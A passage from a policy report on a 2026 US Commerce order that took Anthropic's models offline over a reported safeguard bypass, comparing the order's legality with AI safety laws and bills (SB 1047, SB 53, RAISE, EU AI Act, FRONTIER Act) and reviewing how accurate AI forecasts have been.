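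- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

The first of these is the same as marginal risk, and on Anthropic's evidence Amazon's bypass would score very low on it. An agreed scale of this kind would have given both sides a specific standard to argue over on 12 June. Its weakness is that the companies drafting it also sell the models it would be used to judge.

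### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick relied on two legal powers. One, in the 2018 export control law, lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The other lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence in certain countries.

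Both powers apply to exports, and Anthropic probably wasn't exporting anything. Someone in Toronto who uses Fable 5 types a request and gets an answer but, as Harvard Law Review points out, never receives the model's weights, design or source code. BIS had told companies for years that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export.

Commerce could reply that a user can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has complained of Chinese companies doing this. Harvard Law Review compares distillation to recovering a program's source code from its object code, the form that a computer runs. This is laborious but possible, yet the rules do not count giving object code to a foreigner in the US as an export. If the possibility of recovering source code does not make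 that an export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make giving access to a model one.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found Commerce's legal position at least plausible and looked for narrower versions of it. The weights are the clearest example of a controlled technology, but they stay on Anthropic's servers, so a rule about them would affect only the company's foreign staff. It might have shut out researchers Anthropic needed to fix the bypass. Some of the models' answers might also count as exports, because export rules cover information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole, and Mayer Brown notes that he did not identify any controlled item that the models were necessary for.

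A further problem is that the military-intelligence power concerns a short list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, while Lutnick's order covered citizens of every foreign country. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for seeing a risk from foreign spies, but they found no precedent for a worldwide restriction based on such a risk. One possible defence is that spies can pose as customers from other countries, but the same argument would justify requiring a worldwide licence for almost any online service.

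Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, sued on 23 June to have the order cancelled. It makes software for lawyers that depends on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. The company argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its powers. It described the harm to its business as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", saying it could not regain the ground it was losing to competitors.

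Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Spencer Fane criticized the order, but it had a stake in the dispute because it represented Legion. The critics probably had the better argument about remote access, and an even stronger one about the order's worldwide scope. But no judge ruled on either question, so Commerce can claim the same authority again.

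### How fair was the procedure?

Anthropic had at most a day's notice, and by its own account only 90 minutes. An emergency can justify such short notice, as when a regulator stops the sale of contaminated food before hearing from the manufacturer. The usual safeguard is a prompt hearing afterwards or a short time limit. Lutnick's order had no published end date, and on 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress were still asking what Anthropic had to do to get it lifted. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether Commerce had skipped an interagency process and a public notice that the law on emerging technologies requires.

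Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, partly answered them at a hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he testified that no interagency review had taken place and that an is-informed letter did not require one. That covers one of the two powers Lutnick cited, but leaves open whether the other, a power over emerging technologies that Commerce was using for the first time, required more.

The government gave few reasons. Anthropic said the letter contained no specific details of the security concern and that officials had described the bypass only verbally. The public learned what the letter said because journalists obtained it. When a member of Congress asked Kessler about a reported call from Amazon's chief executive, he replied that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he referred to another part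 of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says researchers from that centre tested both its old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. Commerce has not published an evaluation that identifies a dangerous gap in the safeguards, though even strong safeguards can have one.

It is harder to judge whether the government treated Anthropic like its rivals. An official told Axios that other models were not a threat because they were below the level of Mythos, and that any model that reached it would have to go through the administration. This rule is coherent, but it conflicts with the government's reason for acting that Friday, since the behaviour Amazon reported was well below that level and GPT-5.5 could reproduce it.

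The government's existing dispute with Anthropic also makes the rule harder to believe. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had blacklisted the company after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right. Sacks denied any connection, and the request to OpenAI two weeks later gives his denial some support. Just Security suggested that Commerce could end the speculation by publishing what the threat was, how a company could remove it and whether other models might share it.

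Anthropic had no independent body to appeal to except the courts, where a lawsuit would probably last longer than its lead over competitors. Its other options were to negotiate with the department that had imposed the order or apply to it for a licence. It chose to negotiate and did not join Legion's suit. While its models were still offline, it told reporters that it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter. The companies that sold leaded petrol could read the EPA's evidence and contest it before judges, and even *The Progressive* got a hearing. Anthropic's customers had even less protection than Anthropic, since nobody consulted them when the order began or ended.

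The order may not have been lawful, and even if it was, its legitimacy was weak. Anthropic objected to the lack of a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but not to the government having such a power. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had argued in an essay that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Several bills in Congress would create a power of this kind.

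### The request to OpenAI

While Anthropic was negotiating, OpenAI showed officials its next model, GPT-5.6. The White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and science policy asked the company to limit the release while the government tested the model. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to start with 20 partners, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government was approving access customer by customer. The limited release began on 26 June. OpenAI released the model broadly on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

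OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary (Fortune, 2026). Formally it was, since nobody had sent OpenAI a letter threatening prosecution, but Commerce had just shut down a competitor's models, and refusing would have been risky. When a congressman asked Kessler in July how the government could make the next company cooperate, he said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal". One person familiar with the June order had already described the result to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime".

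The request did less damage than the order. It came before the launch, so no customer lost a tool it already relied on, and the delay lasted 13 days. OpenAI objected mainly to the precedent. In a statement quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, it said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders.

In both cases officials had a say over who got access, and they published no criteria for either list. A hospital or small security company that was left off could not know whether officials had rejected it or had never heard of it. Lutnick also had the right to change the list whenever he chose, so a place on it was not secure.

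### The unpublished framework

Trump's June executive order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework and a way to decide which models it covers. They finished at the start of August. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", using classified tests of its hacking ability. The threshold is also classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), though officials can share it with developers and researchers when they think it appropriate.

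The framework itself was unclassified, but the White House decided not to publish it. An official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies would learn the details. Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know which models were included, where the thresholds were or who the trusted partners would be.

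Some of this secrecy is defensible. If the government published its hacking tests, a developer could train a model to do badly on them, and the tests might reveal weaknesses in real systems. Those reasons do not justify hiding the rules on who is covered, how long a review lasts or what happens when a company disagrees with the result. A small developer cannot plan for a threshold it has never seen. In the Benzene case, the Supreme Court left OSHA to decide what counted as a significant risk, but OSHA had to make its finding in public.

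The framework's reported coverage is also odd. Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining "state-of-the-art", and that it leaves out open models. This choice has some logic, because the most capable models are closed and a voluntary American scheme would have little influence over Chinese developers. But testing before release matters more for an open model of the same ability, because nobody can recall it afterwards. According to the security experts' letter, open models including Kimi K2.7 could already do what Amazon reported.

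### The White House Accord

In a more public next step, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. The commitments are voluntary. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

On 3 December the White House set deadlines for some of them. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

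In June, there was no assessment by people outside the government and the developer's safety team. Outside auditors could provide one, but how much they help will depend on what they are allowed to examine and publish, and on whether officials have to consider their findings before ordering another model offline.

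## How AI laws and bills turn predicted harm into a legal test

The White House framework and the Accord are voluntary, and Commerce had to stretch export law to take Anthropic's models offline. A law written for AI can specify in advance which predicted harms justify a restriction, how likely or imminent they must be, and who decides. California tried to pass such a law in 2024 and failed, partly because critics thought there was too little evidence for the harms it was meant to prevent.

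### SB 1047

The California legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. State senator Scott Wiener wrote it to cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations at a cost of over $100 million. Probably no model on the market had used that much computing power, so the bill would mainly affect models that did not exist yet.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down completely. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as the power grid. The developer would also have needed an outside audit every year from 2026 and would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident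 to the state.

The bill's strictest rule would have banned releasing a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or enable a critical harm. The bill did not express this risk as a probability. The developer would have judged the risk first, and the state attorney general could have asked a court to stop the release. But the heaviest fines would have applied only if a violation had already caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

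Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat in Congress, and seven colleagues urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. They wrote that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties or creating weapons, and that the bill neglected harms already visible, such as discrimination and fake intimate images. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill was not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do and where they are heading. He also thought it wrong to single out models by size, since a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous.

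Lofgren and her colleagues were largely right about the models of the time. In January 2024, the research organisation RAND had reported that teams planning a biological attack with a chatbot's help did not produce significantly better plans than teams using only the internet. But this was weak evidence about the larger models the bill covered. Eight months after the veto, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give significant help. That did not prove the bill's supporters right, but it shows how quickly test results on existing models go out of date.

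### How much evidence should a rule need?

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) answered the evidence objection in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They value evidence, but argue that setting a high bar for it leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks. Developers choose what to publish, so a government that waits for proof without requiring them to report may wait indefinitely. Some harms are easier to measure than others, and a harm that has never happened leaves no record. The tobacco industry used the same demand for better evidence to delay regulation in the 1960s.

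Casper and colleagues address this problem by separating process rules from substantive ones. Substantive rules limit what a developer may build or release, while process rules require steps such as assessing risks, keeping records, reporting incidents and letting outsiders test models. They list 15 goals for regulation that would help governments find and study risks, and argue that governments should pursue these first. Demanding strong evidence of harm before adopting such rules would be circular, because their purpose is to find out whether there is any.

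The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed SB 1047, co-wrote *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani et al., 2025). The paper argues that evidence should inform policy and that policy should also speed up the production of evidence. It calls on governments to encourage testing before release, make developers disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release, and protect independent researchers who test companies' models from retaliation. Many of its co-authors had earlier proposed deciding in advance which policy should follow from which findings.

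The two groups therefore agree on most of what governments should do now. Both would make developers reveal more, and neither thinks a lack of evidence is a good enough reason to do nothing. The main difference is that Casper and colleagues fear companies will use the call for evidence to stall, while Bommasani and colleagues worry more that governments will adopt rules the science does not support.

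SB 1047 contained both process rules, which required safety plans, audits and incident reports, and a substantive rule, which banned releasing a model with an unreasonable risk. The objection about evidence is much stronger against the ban than against the reports, but Newsom had to sign or veto the whole bill, so his veto blocked the reporting requirement too.

Process rules cost money, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. They also cannot stop a dangerous release unless someone has the power to act on the findings. Agreeing on responses in advance would help, because legislators could argue about the trigger before they knew which company it would affect, but it would not help if the tests missed the dangerous ability.

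### California and New York settle for disclosure

After the veto, Newsom asked Li and two other experts to lead a report on frontier AI policy, and Bommasani was one of its lead writers. In the report, published in June 2025, evidence could include predictions based on technical methods and historical experience as well as observed harms. Newsom signed a new bill by Wiener, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed the earlier one.

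SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its heaviest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

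Under SB 53, the developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or notify an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but must do so in court, where the developer can defend itself. No official can block a model under the law because of what it might do. A forecast of harm only requires the developer to document things, so a fairly loose definition of risk is enough.

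New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows SB 53. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much like SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amended law drops the ban. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect in January 2027.

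In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, sees "signs of an emerging consensus" on this kind of law, namely that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. This is close to what Casper and Bommasani both asked for, but it lets developers set their own safety standard. A company that promises to withhold any model above a certain level of hacking ability can be fined for releasing one, while a company that promises only to "consider" the risk probably cannot. The law therefore gives developers a reason to promise less, though customers and journalists can at least compare the published frameworks and see which promises are vague.

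### The European power to recall a model

The EU's AI Act gives regulators more power and uses a broader definition of risk, with no minimum number of deaths. A "systemic risk" is one that comes from the abilities of the most capable general-purpose models and significantly affects the EU market because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

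The law presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and can argue that its model is an exception. If the Commission rejects the argument, the developer has to test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The presumption shifts the burden of proof to the developer only for these duties, and the developer can still sell the model.

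The Commission can tell a developer to reduce the risk from a model if its evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. It can also tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model where this is "necessary and appropriate". Oddly, the Act sets an explicit standard of evidence for the milder measure but not for a recall. The European courts would probably require evidence for a recall too, since they have long refused to let authorities act on a purely hypothetical risk.

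The Commission can fine a developer that ignores such a request up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, but in an emergency the Commission can act first and hear the developer afterwards. The developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. These enforcement powers started to apply on 2 August 2026.

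The voluntary Code of Practice that accompanies the Act also directly calls for forecasts. Developers can sign it to show that they are meeting their duties. Signatories define levels of systemic risk and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level they have reached so far. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and have to explain their assumptions.

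This is a process rule in Casper and colleagues' sense, and it puts little burden on companies. A company might tell the Commission that its models have a 20% chance of reaching the next level of hacking ability within a year. One such estimate proves little, but after several years officials could check how often events that companies had given a 20% chance actually happened. They would then know how much weight to give the company's next forecast. The public would learn less, because signatories send the full framework to the Commission and may publish only a summary.

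### The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed test in the US Congress so far is in the July version of the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a longer draft that would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the shorter bill on 23 July with five cosponsors from both parties, as reported in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

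The FRONTIER Act repeats SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, including the thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in damage. Unlike SB 53, it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Including internal use matters because a developer's most capable model is often one it has not released.

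The procedure would work like this:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing why the danger leaves no time.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request, has to show the developer all the information behind the order, and must demonstrate that "adequate evidence" supports it.
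3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue it, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings, which lasts 90 days.
4. The Secretary can renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, but only with a new finding based on the facts at that point.

The order must also state what would end it, and the Secretary has 14 days to answer a developer's request to lift it. Anthropic had none of these protections in June.

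The bill has some weak points, however. An official chosen by the Secretary can run the hearing. The Secretary has to prepare a technical assessment only if Commerce has published methods for one, so a department that publishes no methods can skip it. Until there is a final order, courts can hear only constitutional challenges. The June shutdown lasted 18 days, so under this bill it could have ended before a judge could review the evidence. A court can overturn a final order if it is arbitrary or unlawful, a lenient standard much like the one under which the EPA's rule on leaded petrol was upheld.

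The bill would also make this the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might get around that by giving a different reason. A future Secretary could use export law again by citing the danger from foreign military intelligence, as Lutnick did in June, and avoiding the word "catastrophic". A developer could challenge this, but it would have to prove in court that fear of a catastrophic cyberattack was a substantial part of the real reason, which is enough under the bill. It would be strange if officials needed more evidence and faced tighter deadlines when they predicted a catastrophe than when they predicted a less serious harm.

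### Three bills and a company's draft

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who cosponsored the July bill, released a summary of a revised version on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revision. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two newer proposals, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

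Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to an announcement carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Trump's June executive order had ruled out such licensing for its voluntary framework, although Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Under a licensing system, the government does not have to predict an emergency to keep a model off the market, because developers cannot release it without approval. Much would then depend on how long the regulator can take to decide and who hears an appeal.

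The SAFE AI Act comes from two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also describes an emergency power to stop models that pose, in Jacobs's words, a "serious and immediate danger". The sponsors promise due process for developers.

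The July FRONTIER Act would have overridden state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which make up most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would also override state AI laws, while imposing a duty of care on AI companies and creating a power to block unsafe models. None of the three current proposals overrides stronger state laws.

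Anthropic's own draft would allow blocking a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. This sounds narrower than the power Amodei called for in June, which covered any model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a narrow power after what happened to its models, though one would protect its competitors just as well.

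| Law or proposal | Predicted harm | How likely or how soon | Who can restrict what | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage | "Unreasonable risk" | The developer must not release the model, and a court can enforce this | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53 | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident | Foreseeable and material | Nobody can block a model. The developer must assess, publish and report | In force |
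| RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 | Nobody can block a model | In force from January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society | Actual or reasonably foreseeable | The Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | In force |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | SB 53's figures, with help for cyber weapons added | Imminent, defined as "present or impending" | The Commerce Secretary can suspend development, release or internal use | Introduced, since revised |
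| MONITOR Act | No particular harm has to be predicted, since release needs approval | No emergency needed | The new regulator can withhold approval | Introduced |
| SAFE AI Act | Failure to meet federal standards, or unacceptable danger | "Serious and immediate" for emergency orders | The Commerce Secretary can block release or order a halt | Discussion draft |
| Anthropic's draft | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | Foreseeable and imminent | The government can block a model | Proposal |

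### One model under each test

In a hypothetical case, a large Californian developer has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ calculations and wants to sell it worldwide. In tests, the model finds and exploits flaws in the software that runs power grids. Nobody is known to have misused the model. Government testers think there is a 5% chance that within a year someone will use it in an attack that causes $2 billion in damage. The developer puts the chance at 0.05%, because it trusts its safeguards and expects grid operators to fix the flaws in time.

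The test under SB 1047 would have been whether the risk was unreasonable. Most people would probably call a 5% chance unreasonable and say that a 0.05% chance may not be. The developer would have used its own figure and released the model. The attorney general could then have sued using the testers' figure, and a judge would have had to choose between the two forecasts with no numerical threshold in the law to compare them with.

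Under SB 53, the developer can release the model as long as it publishes its assessment and keeps to its own framework. It may not have to count this risk as catastrophic. SB 53 covers a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or that helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack that a criminal uses the model to write and then directs personally seems to fit neither description. The FRONTIER Act covers this case by including help with a "cyber weapon".

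In the EU, the model is 30 times over the threshold, so the developer must assess and reduce the risk before selling the model there. The Commission could restrict the model without deciding which probability is right, but it would have to show a court that its concern was more than a guess. The test results should be enough to show this. The Commission would find it harder to show that a recall was proportionate if better safeguards could remove most of the danger.

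The FRONTIER Act sets two different tests. The independent organisations that check the largest developers would assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. The expected damage is $100 million (5% of $2 billion) on the testers' forecast and $1 million on the developer's. If the model is worth $5 billion a year to its users, it passes on either forecast. The Secretary's emergency power requires only that a catastrophic risk be imminent, with no weighing of benefits, so he could suspend a model that the independent organisations had just approved.

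The developer might also argue that rival models can do the same thing, which was Anthropic's best argument in June. One part of the FRONTIER Act leaves room for this argument, because it counts help with a weapon only if the help is "not publicly available". But a separate exclusion for public information applies only if people can get the information from something other than a general-purpose AI model. A court would have to decide whether help from a rival's chatbot is publicly available. If the court decided it is not, the government could restrict a model that adds almost nothing to the existing danger.

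Under the MONITOR Act, the disagreement would work against the developer, which could not release the model while the regulator was deciding. Under the SAFE AI Act, the model would face government tests, and the Secretary could block it if the testers' view prevailed. Anthropic's draft is probably the most favourable to the developer among the laws and bills that let the government block a model, because the harm is clearly foreseeable but may not be imminent.

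In most of these cases, the outcome depends less on the evidence than on who has to act first. The two forecasts differ by a factor of 100, and none of the tests sets a probability threshold for judging whether either is high enough. Given that uncertainty, a developer is better off if it may release its system until someone stops it than if it has to wait for approval.

### What "imminent" excludes

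In ordinary language, an imminent attack is one that is about to happen. On that reading, the hypothetical model presents no imminent risk, because nobody is known to be planning an attack, and if one comes it may be 11 months away. An official would have to wait until somebody was preparing to use the model, and by then it might be too late to do much.

The FRONTIER Act's definition is much wider. The Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster. The risk must therefore be imminent, but the disaster can come later. For example, a model on sale today that might well be used in an attack next year presents a risk today. "Impending" seems to also cover a model that is a few weeks from being finished.

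The US Supreme Court read similar words this way in *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), a case about a hazardous waste law that applies to an "imminent and substantial endangerment". The court held that the threat had to be present, but its effects could be felt later. KFC lost because it had already cleaned up the contaminated soil and the danger was over.

A developer could reasonably reply that if any present risk is imminent, the word adds almost nothing, and an emergency power becomes a general power to take models off the market. Congress presumably put "imminent" in the bill to prevent that. Judges usually follow a definition when a law contains one, so the Secretary would have the stronger argument, but stating the intended meaning in the bill would be safer. The phrase "immediate danger" in the SAFE AI Act has the same ambiguity, and Anthropic's draft could have it too.

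A third way to understand imminence comes from the debate among international lawyers about when a country may strike first in self-defence. Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed in 2012 that one factor should be whether there will be another chance to prevent the attack. This suits AI rather well, because the last chance to act on an open model comes before publication, even if the first attack is a year away. Action is less urgent if the developer can still switch the model off next month. Neither the FRONTIER definition nor the usual meaning of "imminent" considers whether there will be a later chance to act.

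Other harms fall outside the tests under any reading of "imminent". SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act count only damage from a single incident. If criminals used a model in 1,000 separate attacks on hospitals, each causing $5 million in damage, the total would be $5 billion, but no single attack would come near $1 billion. It is unclear whether a court would treat such a campaign as one incident. Harm that builds gradually, such as the effect of constant AI-written propaganda on elections, does not count.

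The forecast behind Anthropic's November announcement, that AI will speed up AI research, is also a poor fit because there may be no particular model to suspend. The danger is that AI will progress too fast for people to check. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act is the first bill to deal with this directly. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to stay within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to maintain a set level of human oversight. That could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research, and it would have to rest on a forecast, because such a limit is meant to apply before progress becomes too fast to check.

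It makes sense to require imminent harm before an official can act without a hearing, but much less sense to require it before the government can act at all. When a serious harm is probably two years off, there is time to test the model, publish the evidence, hear the developer and let a court check the result. The SAFE AI Act roughly follows this division, with emergency orders for immediate dangers and ordinary safety standards for the rest. But the emergency power would be available almost at once, while most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. In the meantime, unless the danger was immediate, the government could not use the Act to stop a model, even one dangerous enough to fail the planned standards.

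## How accurate forecasts about AI have been

An authority that restricts an AI model because of expected harm is forecasting what the model will be able to do, who will use that ability, and how much harm will result. When the US Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline, for instance, it was predicting that people could get the model to find and exploit software flaws, that foreign military intelligence would do so, and that US security would suffer. Each of these forecasts can be right when the others are wrong. Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve, but they have sometimes overestimated how useful it would be for doing harm.

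### Scoring a forecast

If someone gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, that doesn't prove the forecast wrong. But over many forecasts, people can check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. About 70% of the events that a forecaster gave a 70% chance should have happened. A calibrated forecast can still be useless. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

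Scoring rules also reward forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score, as used here, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both scores, and forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe.

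| Stated probability | Brier score if it happens | Logarithmic score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't | Logarithmic score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.6 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| One in a million | 1.00 | 13.8 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most when something very unlikely happens. A forecaster who gave it a 1% chance and one who gave it a one-in-a-million chance get almost the same Brier score, but the second forecaster's logarithmic score is three times as bad. A forecaster who called the event impossible gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score, which later accurate forecasts cannot offset.

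### What AI would be able to do

A few years ago there was little sign that forecasters were underestimating AI progress. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, looked at 111 AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, 69 of which had clear answers by June 2023. It also described a 2021 analysis that had found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters tended to expect faster progress than occurred.

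The more recent record is very different. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd scored 18 months of forecasts, including some Todd made in August 2025 as a member of a forecasting panel. The panel's forecasts came from AI experts, the public and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events such as elections and wars.

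| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of programming task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
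| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd had expected faster progress on the two tests than most forecasters did, so the typical forecaster missed by even more. Superforecasters and the public did worst, AI experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Todd found that the leaders' predictions for the next six months would have been fairly accurate as predictions for the next six to 18 months. This counts somewhat against dismissing their forecasts because they profit from excitement about AI.

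Todd gives two reasons for the error. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether that would last, so Todd often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd had also misread how test scores rise. When progress is steady, going from 2% to 4% takes about as long as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can become a high one sooner than it might seem.

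Todd had also expected a wide gap in mathematics between solving problems with known answers and having new ideas, and gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw the progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd chose which forecasts to score, and other selections show smaller errors. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares survey forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the median forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. These forecasters expected a higher FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 than Todd expected at the end of 2026, so it was possible to foresee the faster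 progress. Their largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking, which is the ability that led to the most drastic AI restriction so far. Their forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

Some forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all programming to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on its quantitative predictions was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. But *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's rate was around $65 billion.

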